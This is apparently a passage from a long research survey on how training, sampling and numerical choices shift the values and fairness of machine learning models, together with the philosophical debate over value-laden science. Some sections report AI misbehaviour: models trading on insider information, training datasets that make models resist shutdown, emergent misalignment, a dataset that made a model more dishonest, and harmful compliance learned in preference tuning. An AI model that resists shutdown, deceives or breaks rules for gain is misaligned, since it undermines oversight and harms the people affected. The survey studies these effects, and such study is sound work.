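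Two further tests help show which problems come from the sampler. On 250 questions from international opinion surveys, at a temperature of 1, peeking reduced the variety of answers to less than half of what the model's probabilities implied. For 14% to 16% of the questions, the sampler caused one answer to take at least 90% of the responses, although the model had given no answer a probability above 70%. In the other test, a text introduced someone who uses the pronoun "xe". LLaDA used the wrong pronoun 95% of the time, but its initial probabilities had already implied an error rate of 96%, so no sampling rule that follows those probabilities would have solved the problem.

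### Temperature in ordinary language models

For models that write from left to right, the 2026 evidence on temperature conflicts. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of temperature on cultural values in any of eleven models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that temperature changed one model's rate of rule-breaking by up to 48 percentage points.

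Didenko and colleagues gave the models 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Each model's choices placed it on two scales, from obedient to emancipative and from sacred to secular. The team presented every scenario at least 30 times at a temperature of 0 and again at the temperature each model's developer recommends. Average scores didn't differ significantly between the two settings, and the models ranked in almost the same order (correlations of 0.97 and 0.99).

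This is good evidence against a large change in the averages, but smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. The team reports that reliably detecting a three-point shift would take about 1,000 scenarios. Two of the eleven models gave the same answers as each other in every scenario at a temperature of 0, so there may have been only ten different models. An average over many scenarios can also stay constant while individual answers change. If a model chooses the emancipative option 60% of the time in one scenario and 40% in another, a temperature of 0 changes these to 100% and 0%. The average is still 50%, but someone who asks about either scenario now gets the same answer every time.

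Che and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model they used for comparison, may be an example. The share of its stories with women as main characters changed little, from 78.6% at a temperature of 1 to 81.7% at 0. But at 0 the model should write essentially the same story each time it gets the same prompt, which removes any variety that prompt produced at 1.

Libert and colleagues looked in much more detail at one scenario, in which a simulated trading agent can make a profitable trade by illegally using inside information. They ran seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

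| Model | Rate of rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, lower above that |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upward |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as temperature rises |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% at every temperature |

Repeated sets of 300 runs at one temperature differed by 3 to 10 points, so noise can't account for the rise in DeepSeek's rate. The rate peaked at a temperature of 0.6 and then declined. If it came from a single choice between two fixed options, the less likely option's share would have kept rising until the temperature reached 1. A more likely explanation is that temperature affects every word the agent writes before it acts, and a different early sentence can lead to a different decision.

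In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare pairs of countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice. Across six temperatures from 0 to 1, 8 of 150 statistical comparisons were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual threshold of 0.05. Changing the task around the question, for example from a news article to a Reddit post, produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons.

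So having a model write before it chooses doesn't by itself make temperature important. But Trhlik and colleagues counted only decisions that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two countries, which excluded about a fifth of the trials. The excluded trials were probably the closest calls, where temperature can change the result most. In a choice between two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of a 40% option by nine percentage points, but that of a 1% option by less than one.

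The studies are easier to reconcile if temperature matters mainly when a model is close to undecided, or when an early word can change the course of a long answer. Three of Libert and colleagues' models never broke the rules, so temperature had no rule-breaking to amplify. The kind of question also seems to matter. Didenko and colleagues found no significant change in the cultural scores of DeepSeek V3.2, a close relative of the model whose rule-breaking rose tenfold. But no experiment has given the same models both kinds of task, and a single insider-trading scenario can't show how common such large changes are.

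Wording can matter even more than temperature. Libert and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 and changed details of the trading scenario that should have been irrelevant, such as the company's name. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of rule-breaking ranged from 0% to 88.7% across versions of the scenario.

None of the three teams tracked accuracy on a separate task as the temperature changed, so their comparisons don't show that performance stayed the same. Temperature can affect accuracy. Didenko and colleagues cite a worked example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score on true-or-false questions from 2/3 to 3/4. A developer should therefore test two temperatures before assuming that they perform equally well.

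Researchers who study a model's opinions sometimes avoid the problem by not sampling. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, calculated political scores from the probabilities of each possible answer. This removes the noise of individual draws, but the result describes the model at a temperature of 1. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%, its score will be close to the middle, but a person who uses it at a temperature of 0 will always see it agree.

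Others use a high temperature to make a model's answers vary as much as people's. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that language models usually give less varied survey answers than people do. They steered models toward the views of groups such as Germans or conservatives, then drew 500 answers to each of 193 questions at a temperature of 0.9. Neither of their two steering methods reproduced the correlations between people's opinions, such as when people who support one policy tend to oppose another. A higher temperature is unlikely to fix that, because it adds randomness to each answer separately. It can make the number of dissenters more realistic, but it doesn't make each dissenter's answers consistent with one another.

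### When outputs become training data

Sampling settings affect training only if a developer trains a model on the sampled outputs, as with a teacher model's answers, or scores them in reinforcement learning. In either case, a setting that previously affected only the text people read can also change the next model's parameters.

Suppose a model gives a minority option 40%, and a developer trains a second model entirely on answers the first one wrote at a temperature of 0.5. If the second model learns those answers perfectly, it gives the option 31%. If the developer repeats the process with the same temperature, the third model gives it 16% and the fourth 4%. Mixing in human text slows the decline and eventually stops it. If half of every training set is human text in which the option stays at 40%, its share settles at 25%, because

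½ × 40% + ½ × 10% = 25%,

where 10% is the share that a temperature of 0.5 leaves to a 25% option.

This has some experimental support. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study of such feedback loops, in which Taori and Hashimoto found that measures of bias stay stable only when a model's outputs behave like samples from the distribution it has learned. A temperature of 1 is meant to meet that condition in an ordinary model, while a low temperature or a peeking rule breaks it. Che and colleagues didn't train another model on LLaDA's stories. If a developer did, the new model would learn about managers from text in which 21% of them are women, although LLaDA's probabilities implied 66%.

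In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the answers that the software samples. Suppose the software draws eight answers to each question, and the model gives one kind of answer a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 1, that kind appears at least once for 57% of questions. At 0.5, its probability falls to 1.2%, and it appears for only 9%. Training can't directly reward an answer that the software never draws, even if the reward model would have scored it highest. To measure how much this matters, a developer could train two copies of a model with the same reward model but different sampling temperatures, then compare their benchmark scores and their choices.

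## How can values that benchmarks miss be detected?

Two models trained on different data will almost always behave differently in some way, but so will two models that differ only in their random seed. To show that a training choice encodes a value, a developer has to separate the choice's effect from the variation between seeds.

### The retraining test

The most direct test has five steps:

1. Change one design choice and keep everything else the same.
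2. Train several models under each option, each with its own random seed.
3. Check that performance is equal within a tolerance fixed in advance.
4. Measure one behaviour, also chosen in advance.
5. Compare the average shift in that behaviour with the variation between seeds.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether filling in missing incomes, instead of dropping the incomplete records, increases migrants' disadvantage under its model. It trains five models each way and measures how much more often each one rejects creditworthy migrants than creditworthy citizens. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for two possible outcomes.

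| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shift: rows dropped | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Real shift: incomes filled in | 9.1 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Noise: rows dropped | 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Noise: incomes filled in | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5.2 |

If the bank had trained only one model per option, with seed 1, it would have seen a four-point shift in both cases. With five seeds, it can calculate the standard error of the difference between the averages,

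√(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between seeds and n is the number of seeds per option. In the first case this is 0.44 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 5.0 for the shift. In the second it is 1.16 points, and the interval runs from −2.5 to 2.9. The second result doesn't prove that filling in incomes is harmless, because a shift of almost three points is still possible. Halving the standard error would take four times as many seeds.

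A claim of equal performance needs the same care. If the bank finds no significant difference in accuracy, it may have trained too few models to detect one. A better check is whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, an interval from −0.3 to 0.7 is enough to call the two options equal, while an interval from −0.9 to 1.3 leaves the question open.

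Few of the experiments in earlier sections complete all five steps. Tice and colleagues, for example, had only one pretraining run per condition.

### Multiverse analysis

The retraining test varies one choice and keeps everything else fixed, but the effect of a choice can depend on the others. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis for a similar problem in their own research. They repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of decisions and examine all the results.

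Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this method to fairness in machine learning. Their models used US census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave out race, sex, both or neither as inputs | 4 |
| Drop certain racial groups from the training data, or keep all | 5 |
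| Scale numerical columns | 2 |
| Group ages into bands | 4 |
| Group incomes into bands | 4 |
| Convert categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| Balance the split between training and test data | 4 |
| Cutoff for the final prediction | 3 |

The team trained and scored a model for each of the 61,440 combinations of options. They measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which compares racial groups on how often the model correctly labels insured people as insured and how often it wrongly labels uninsured people as insured. The score is the largest gap between any two groups on either rate, so 0 means both rates are the same for every group and 1 is the worst possible result.

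The scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. Accuracy also varied, from 41.9% to 72.2%, so many of these choices did affect performance. But most models had similar F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false positives, and fairness still varied widely among those models. Across all the combinations, the correlation between the F1 score and the fairness gap was only 0.15.

The team ranked the decisions by how much of the variance in fairness each one explained. In simplified form, the method averages the fairness scores of all models that share an option, then measures how much these averages differ between a decision's options. A decision's influence is the share of the total variance that these differences explain. The same method can measure interactions, where the effect of one decision depends on another.

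The way the team split the data explained 37.5% of the variance, its interaction with the cutoff explained 31.3%, and the cutoff alone explained 8.1%. No other decision explained more than 0.5% by itself, including leaving out race, which developers might expect to matter most. The same was true of scaling, but scaling has its largest effect on models that compare people by distance, and none of the four model types does that. The effect of the split depended on the cutoff. When the cutoff labelled the lowest-scoring 10% of people as uninsured, the average gap was 0.99 if the split balanced the number of insured people, and 0.21 to 0.25 under the other three ways of splitting.

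Simson and colleagues call the influence of the split surprising, but some of it may come from the measurement. Changing the split changes both the training data and the test set. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, so a test set of 30,000 people would contain about three of its members. An error or two among three people can push the largest gap between groups close to 1. The team repeated the analysis with five seeds and got similar results, so a single unlucky split is unlikely to be the explanation, but very small groups are a problem in every split.

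A full multiverse analysis is practical only when models take little compute to train. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the combinations, or about 600 models, was enough to identify the most influential decisions but not to rank the minor ones reliably. The estimates from this sample correlated at 0.996 with the full results. They studied one task and don't claim that the same decisions would matter most elsewhere.

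### Picking a flattering score

The team then varied only how they evaluated each model. They measured either the largest gap between any two racial groups or the gap between white people and everyone else combined, included or excluded small groups, and used the full test data or one of six subsets. This gave 28 ways to score a model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart.

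One model whose scores varied by a typical amount scored 0.64 on the full test data when the team compared all the groups separately. It scored 1.00 on San Francisco residents alone, but 0.02 on the full data when the team combined everyone who wasn't white into one group. A company could accurately report the 0.02 and leave out the other scores, which Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking. This requires no change to the model, and anyone who saw all 28 scores would notice it.

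A developer who trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap can also mislead themselves, because part of that model's advantage is likely to be luck on the test set. Ganesh and colleagues warn that choosing among many trained models risks this kind of overfitting. The developer needs fresh data to find out how much of the advantage is real.

### Predicting effects from training data

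Nobody can retrain a large language model thousands of times, so researchers have looked for ways to predict a shift before training. Audits of quality filters measure how the filters change the data, but predicting the effect on the model is harder.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether experts can detect such effects by reading the training data. They assembled 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary chatbot training data but increase an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century. They showed examples from 64 of these datasets to machine learning researchers, who guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would increase. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because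 most of the datasets increased several of the behaviours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but about 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. When the team counted only the behaviour it had designed each dataset to increase, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

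The team had searched for datasets with hidden effects, so these results don't show how often ordinary data have them. Some of the effects disappeared when the team trained on the same dataset again. But such effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a dataset about business skills turned out, after release, to have made the company's Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest.

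Other researchers simulate the effect of training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran training examples through a model and averaged its internal activity into a list of numbers, h. They then added h to the model's activity, a, while it answered test questions:

new activity = a + αh,

where α sets the strength. This works like a steering vector, except that it comes from the training data instead of from an instruction. If the model's answers shift, the team predicts that training on the data would shift them in the same direction.

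They tried this on datasets that train a model to favour a particular animal, place or leader without obviously referring to it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, found nothing suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
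| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, the predicted effect was in the right direction but far too small, and for New York City it was in the wrong direction. These results also overstate the method's accuracy, because the team tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best one. A developer who hadn't trained the model yet wouldn't know which value was best, and the choice affects the prediction. In a separate test on Reagan, the prediction was 18% to 21% with an α of 2 but 0% to 12% with an α of 3.

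*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more consistent forecast for a different problem, in which narrow training on data such as insecure code makes a model misbehave more broadly. The team made the forecast from the model before this training and checked it by training with three seeds. For insecure code, predicted and actual changes correlated at about 0.79. The correlation was as strong after 20 training steps as after 375, so a very short trial run might reveal much of the change, if the result holds for other behaviours.

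### Comparing two models

The simplest way to compare two models is to ask both the same questions. The log-ratio between two models' word probabilities and the one-run estimate of a diffusion model's leaning are precise versions of this, but both require someone to choose the question. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary evaluations can find only the differences their designers had in mind. A more open-ended method is to have a language model examine both models' outputs and describe any systematic differences.

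In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for differences in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave both models the same text and trained a separate network, called a crosscoder, to reconstruct the models' activity from 131,072 features. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity, often linked to an idea. Crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, so the researchers reserved some features for each model. The crosscoder reconstructed each model's activity using only the shared features and those reserved for that model. A reserved feature should therefore represent something the other model lacks.

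They found political features without searching for them specifically. One of Qwen's features was linked to the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one of Llama's to American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how the model handled subjects sensitive in China. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model claim that America was superior, but weakening it had no interpretable effect.

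The researchers also tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, so they could check its answers. It found more of the real differences than earlier crosscoders did, but usually reported more false ones. They consider this a good trade for safety checks, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

As with Gemma and Llama, this kind of comparison can show that two models differ, but not which training decision is responsible. A developer may not need access to the models' internal activity, because Kempf and colleagues found that an improved output-based method did about as well as one based on internal features.

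### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Data attribution tries to find the training examples that caused a behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied it to the preference tuning of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. The training set contained 378,341 pairs of answers, and GPT-4o had graded them to decide which answer in each pair was better.

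The researchers represented each change in behaviour as a vector v. They took the model's average internal activity on the answer it gave after preference tuning and subtracted its activity on the answer it had given before. For each training pair, they calculated a similar vector, w, by subtracting the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the favoured one. They used the version of the model from before preference tuning for both vectors. The score of a pair was the cosine similarity

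v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is close to 1 if the pair pushes the model in the same direction as the change in behaviour, and close to −1 if it pushes the opposite way.

Xiao and Aranguri grouped prompts and training pairs with similar scores and found several habits the model had learned. It used more bold headings, wrote longer replies to greetings, and complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before preference tuning. The last habit came from pairs in which a harmful answer was graded above a refusal. The automated process that generated the data had produced these pairs unintentionally.

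To confirm the cause, the researchers repeated the preference tuning after changing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the set. Removing the pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping the favoured and rejected answers reduced it by 78%. This shows that the pairs contributed as a group, but not that each one did.

Attribution is less certain without retraining. Influence functions, a standard technique, estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, note that influence functions require a lot of computation and can favour examples with similar wording over examples with similar meaning. They developed a method based on concepts inside the model that needs less computation and performed comparably. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most influential examples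 differed from one model to another, and that nobody could check the estimates for individual examples without retraining that would take a very large amount of computation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make.

The next table compares the resources these methods need and what they can establish. The figures for the first four come from Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Jiralerspong and Bricken, and Xiao and Aranguri, respectively.

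| Method | Example of cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | 2.6 minutes of a researcher's time per dataset | What the data contain |
| Simulating the effect of training | 10% to 27% of the computing time that training takes | A forecast of the shift |
| Comparing internal features | Processing 100 million pairs of activity records | That two models differ |
| Ranking training examples | $30 to $500 for 378,341 pairs | Which examples to suspect |
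| Retraining | One training run per option and seed | That a choice caused the shift |

The cheaper methods are most useful for deciding which retraining experiments are worth paying for.

### Missed values and false alarms

All of these methods can miss a value that nobody thought to measure. Xiao and Aranguri say that standard safety tests would not have caught OLMo 2's harmful behaviour, because those tests don't cover the conditions that trigger it. Open-ended comparisons help, but they produce a list of differences, and someone still has to recognise that one of them matters more than a stylistic difference such as more frequent bold headings.

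Measuring more behaviours makes a miss less likely but a false alarm more likely. Suppose a developer tests 20 behaviours at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the training choice affects none of them. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. With five seeds per option, a shift then has to be about 4.3 standard errors from zero instead of 2.3. The real shift in the bank example, at about nine standard errors, would still pass, but many smaller real shifts would not. Researchers can also search for shifts on one set of models and test questions, then retest the most promising ones on a new set.

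Some fairness audits implicitly make many comparisons. An auditor might find the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates and test the difference between them. Six groups form 15 pairs, so if the auditor tests the widest gap as though they had chosen that pair in advance, chance differences will look significant too often. Zhang and Chu (2026) included such a test in *Same Model, Different People* because they wanted to examine the procedures an auditor might use, including their flaws.

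### When the measuring tool has its own defaults

Zhang and Chu mainly studied the precision of computer arithmetic, a setting that audit reports rarely mention. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the rounding depends on the software, the chip and the settings. TensorFlow, a popular machine learning library, uses a reduced-precision format called TF32 by default on newer Nvidia chips.

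A model that makes yes-or-no decisions compares a score s with a cutoff t. If rounding changes the score by δ, the decision can change only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|.

Rounding can change the result for people close to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, someone with a score of 0.5003 should pass, but a rounding error of −0.0004 lowers the score to 0.4999 and they fail.

The researchers kept the model, records, cutoff and audit code the same, and changed only how the computer ran the model. Their data covered income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. For Qwen3-4B, a language model, they compared 204,204 decisions with those from a high-precision reference.

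| Setting | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit arithmetic | 0 |
| TF32 on an Nvidia H100 | 41 |
| TF32 on an Nvidia RTX 4090 | 39 |
| 8-bit deployment on an H100 | 3,654 |

TF32 changed different sets of decisions on the two chips. Their overlap implies that only about 22 decisions changed on both, so which people got a different answer depended partly on the hardware.

These few changes under TF32 did not alter any audit result in the tests the researchers had planned. In a later analysis that weighted people to represent the population, one gap rose from 0.04999 to just over 0.05, the limit for passing.

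The 8-bit settings had larger effects. Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, classified 54% of people as employed, up from 45% with standard arithmetic. The gap between the rates for men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which brought the model within an audit limit of 5 points. But when the researchers made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the 8-bit version's gap was 5.4 points, which exceeds the limit, so it wasn't necessarily fairer. Deploying a model in 8-bit format can also change its stored parameters and the software that runs it, so arithmetic may not be the only cause.

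No setting changed any result under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that flags any group selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. At the cutoffs fixed before the study, every pass-or-fail result that did change had a confidence interval that included the limit, so an auditor who reported the interval would have had reason to call the result undecided under either setting.

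Retraining with a new random seed changed 6 of 60 audit results for a small neural network, while switching to lower-precision TF32 arithmetic changed none. But a company can change its numerical settings after an audit by moving the same model to cheaper hardware. It could also look for settings under which the model passes, much as it could look for a way to group people by race that makes the model look better. Zhang and Chu therefore propose that the auditor, not the company, list the acceptable settings before scoring the model, then report how much the results vary among them.

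## Are these choices arbitrary or value-laden?

Suppose developers fill in missing incomes when training a bank's model. People might call that choice "value-laden" if it makes the model reject more creditworthy migrants, if the developers acted on a value when they made it, or if they would need a value to defend it. A retraining test can establish only the first of these. Because the term has these different meanings, two people can disagree about whether a choice is value-laden and both be right.

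### Four meanings of "value-laden"

*On "Value-Laden" Science* (Ward, 2021) distinguishes four ways values can relate to a choice. They can cause it, be affected by it, motivate it or justify it. These values are non-epistemic, such as fairness, health or profit, as opposed to epistemic values such as accuracy or simplicity, which are standards that people take to serve the search for truth.

Ward gives examples of each relation in a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*:

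- **Cause.** In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that biomedical research had neglected female organisms, asked researchers to report data by sex. A biologist who follows the policy without a thought for equality still makes a choice that someone's concern for equality caused.
- **Effect.** Meteorologists who build a model of storm surges affect which towns evacuate, and so who survives.
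- **Motive.** A scientist studies chestnut blight because the disease devastated her home town.
- **Justification.** A study of the Covid-19 virus and a count of the ants in someone's garden would both produce knowledge. The case for funding only the first rests on human health.

Motives and justifications can differ. Ward imagines a man who becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his friends. Animal welfare also justifies his choice, but it isn't why he made it.

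A bank that drops incomplete records because its software does so by default has no motive concerning migrants, but the choice may still affect them. Value encoding is closest to Ward's relation of effect but narrower, because the effect has to recur when the developers retrain the model.

Almost every training choice is value-laden under two of the meanings, for reasons Sterkenburg gives in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), following Ward. Somebody decided that the project was worth doing, so values are among the causes of everything that came after. And if errors have practical consequences, then a choice that influences errors affects things people value, almost by definition. Sterkenburg therefore concentrates on motives and justifications. For a developer, though, only the existence of an effect is trivial. A filter obviously affects something, but it took experiments to find out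 what and how much.

Sterkenburg notes that the philosopher Eric Winsberg rejects accounts that explain values through people's psychology, and that he counts Ward's scheme among them.

### Johnson's argument

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could design a value-free algorithm. She argues that the answer is no:

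1. Machine learning draws conclusions that go beyond its data.
2. Any set of data fits more than one such conclusion.
3. Choosing between them therefore takes further assumptions.
4. Nobody can cleanly divide these assumptions into epistemic and social ones.
5. Any conclusion may be wrong, and accepting that risk requires a judgement about what an error would cost.

A small example shows why data never settle a conclusion. Suppose a program has seen three cases, in which inputs of 1, 2 and 3 gave outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The rule y = x fits them perfectly, but so does

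y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. For an input of 4, this formula predicts 4 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Most people would choose c = 0 because it gives the simplest rule, but the preference for simple rules isn't in the data.

Philosophers of science have long accepted that choosing between theories involves values of some kind. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed the standards scientists use: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" allow scientists to use these epistemic values when the data don't settle a conclusion, but not moral or political ones. The blog post *Why values and science* (2016) points out that someone can accept Kuhn's list and still hold that no other values are relevant to choosing a theory, so calling simplicity a value doesn't refute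 the ideal. Johnson therefore has to show that the distinction between epistemic values and moral or political ones doesn't hold.

### Can anyone separate epistemic values from social ones?

For this step Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list with a feminist alternative. Kuhn's list favours theories that agree with accepted ones, while the alternative favours novel theories because accepted ones had sometimes helped to hide women's disadvantages. Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's work.

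Somebody who prefers consistency to novelty has to justify that preference, and the justification may depend on whether they are content with how things are. Similarly, a developer who chooses a simple model over a flexible one has to explain why simplicity matters in this case, since it isn't always better. That probably means saying what the program is for and who will use it.

The other argument is that a standard can absorb social values from the setting where people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Women's bodies process the drug differently on average, and about twenty years later researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats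 the male body as the default.

The example supports her less firmly than it seems. The assumption that one dose suited everyone was false, and a trial comparing men with women could have shown this. A defender of the value-free ideal could say that the researchers paid too little attention to accuracy, which is on Kuhn's list. But that doesn't explain why the assumption seemed safe enough to leave untested for so long.

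Longino questions what justifies standards such as simplicity, speed and agreement with earlier practice. Her question is harder to avoid when two training options score the same, because the developer can't use measured accuracy to choose between them and has to use a standard like these instead.

### The cost of being wrong

Johnson's last premise comes from Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. How much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson adapts Rudner's example of belt buckles, which need much more careful testing if they are for car seats than for trousers. The risk of accepting a false conclusion, or rejecting a true one, is called inductive risk.

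A bank's cutoff shows how costs enter the calculation. Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay, a the cost of approving someone who defaults, and r the cost of rejecting someone who would have repaid. The expected cost of approval is (1 − p)a and that of rejection is pr, so the bank should approve when

p > a / (a + r).

Suppose a bank approves a loan when p, the probability that the applicant will repay, is above a cutoff. If approving someone who defaults is as bad as rejecting someone who would have repaid, the cutoff should be 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the cutoff should be 0.8. The bank can estimate p from past loans, but those records don't determine how much weight it should give to the harm a rejected applicant suffers.

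Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, arguing in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientific reasoning logically requires non-epistemic values even in its internal stages. Karaca (2021) makes a similar argument in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* about building models that sort cases into two classes. The training procedure minimises a measure of error, and developers can make one kind of error count more than the other. Since the data don't determine how much each kind should count, he argues, developers have to make social value judgements while building the model, before anyone decides whether to use it.

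According to Sterkenburg, Karaca treats counting all errors equally as simply maximising accuracy, but Sterkenburg thinks that nothing epistemic forces a developer to count them that way. The loan models from the first section support Sterkenburg's view. One misjudged 50 city applicants and 50 rural ones, and the other misjudged 20 and 80, so they tied on accuracy. They do equal harm only if an error is equally bad wherever the applicant lives. If a wrong decision harms a rural applicant twice as much, perhaps because there is no other bank nearby, then counting each city error as 1, the total harm is 150 for the first model and 180 for the second.

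Johnson applies the argument to COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of its scores and found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable standards of fairness conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. The table gives an invented example.

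| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Others the tool flags | 75 (15%) | 30 (3.75%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |

The tool catches the same proportion of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. But among people who wouldn't reoffend, those in Group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. A developer can equalise these false flag rates only by giving up one of the other two equalities, unless the tool never flags anyone who wouldn't reoffend. Johnson takes this as evidence that disputes over fairness measures are about whose errors matter more.

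Richard Jeffrey's classic 1956 reply to Rudner was that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey can use the same probability that a vaccine is safe, and each can decide whether that probability is high enough. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which could also be a mistake.

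A language model comes close to Jeffrey's division of labour, since it produces probabilities and a separate sampling rule turns them into words. But most users never see the probabilities or choose the rule. Johnson similarly argues that even if machine learning programs could calculate probabilities without relying on any values, most go on to classify people or make predictions about them.

Another objection concerns how much inductive risk proves. In *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2016), de Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that the argument, like the ideal it attacks, assumes that social values have no proper role in determining what the evidence is. The bank may set its cutoff at 0.8 because of its values, but those values give no reason to believe that a particular applicant will default.

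### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg objects to Johnson's argument that machine learning is value-laden, and mainly to her claim that nobody can separate epistemic values from social ones. He doesn't claim that machine learning is value-free. He largely sets aside the argument from inductive risk, though he acknowledges that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument of this kind.

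His first point is that a developer can have epistemic motives for an assumption. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. They designed it to detect the same small shapes everywhere in an image, because a feature that helps identify a digit in one place is likely to help in another. The data alone didn't determine this design. The team drew on what they knew about images, and they wanted the network to read new digits correctly.

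Sterkenburg also argues that general learning rules can have epistemic justifications. One basic rule is to choose, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples:

choose the h in H that minimises (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where H is the set of candidates, n is the number of examples, and the bracket counts 1 for each wrong label. If H isn't too complex and the examples are independent draws from the same population as future cases, mathematicians can prove that the chosen model will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best candidate. In a standard version for N candidates,

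n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / ε²

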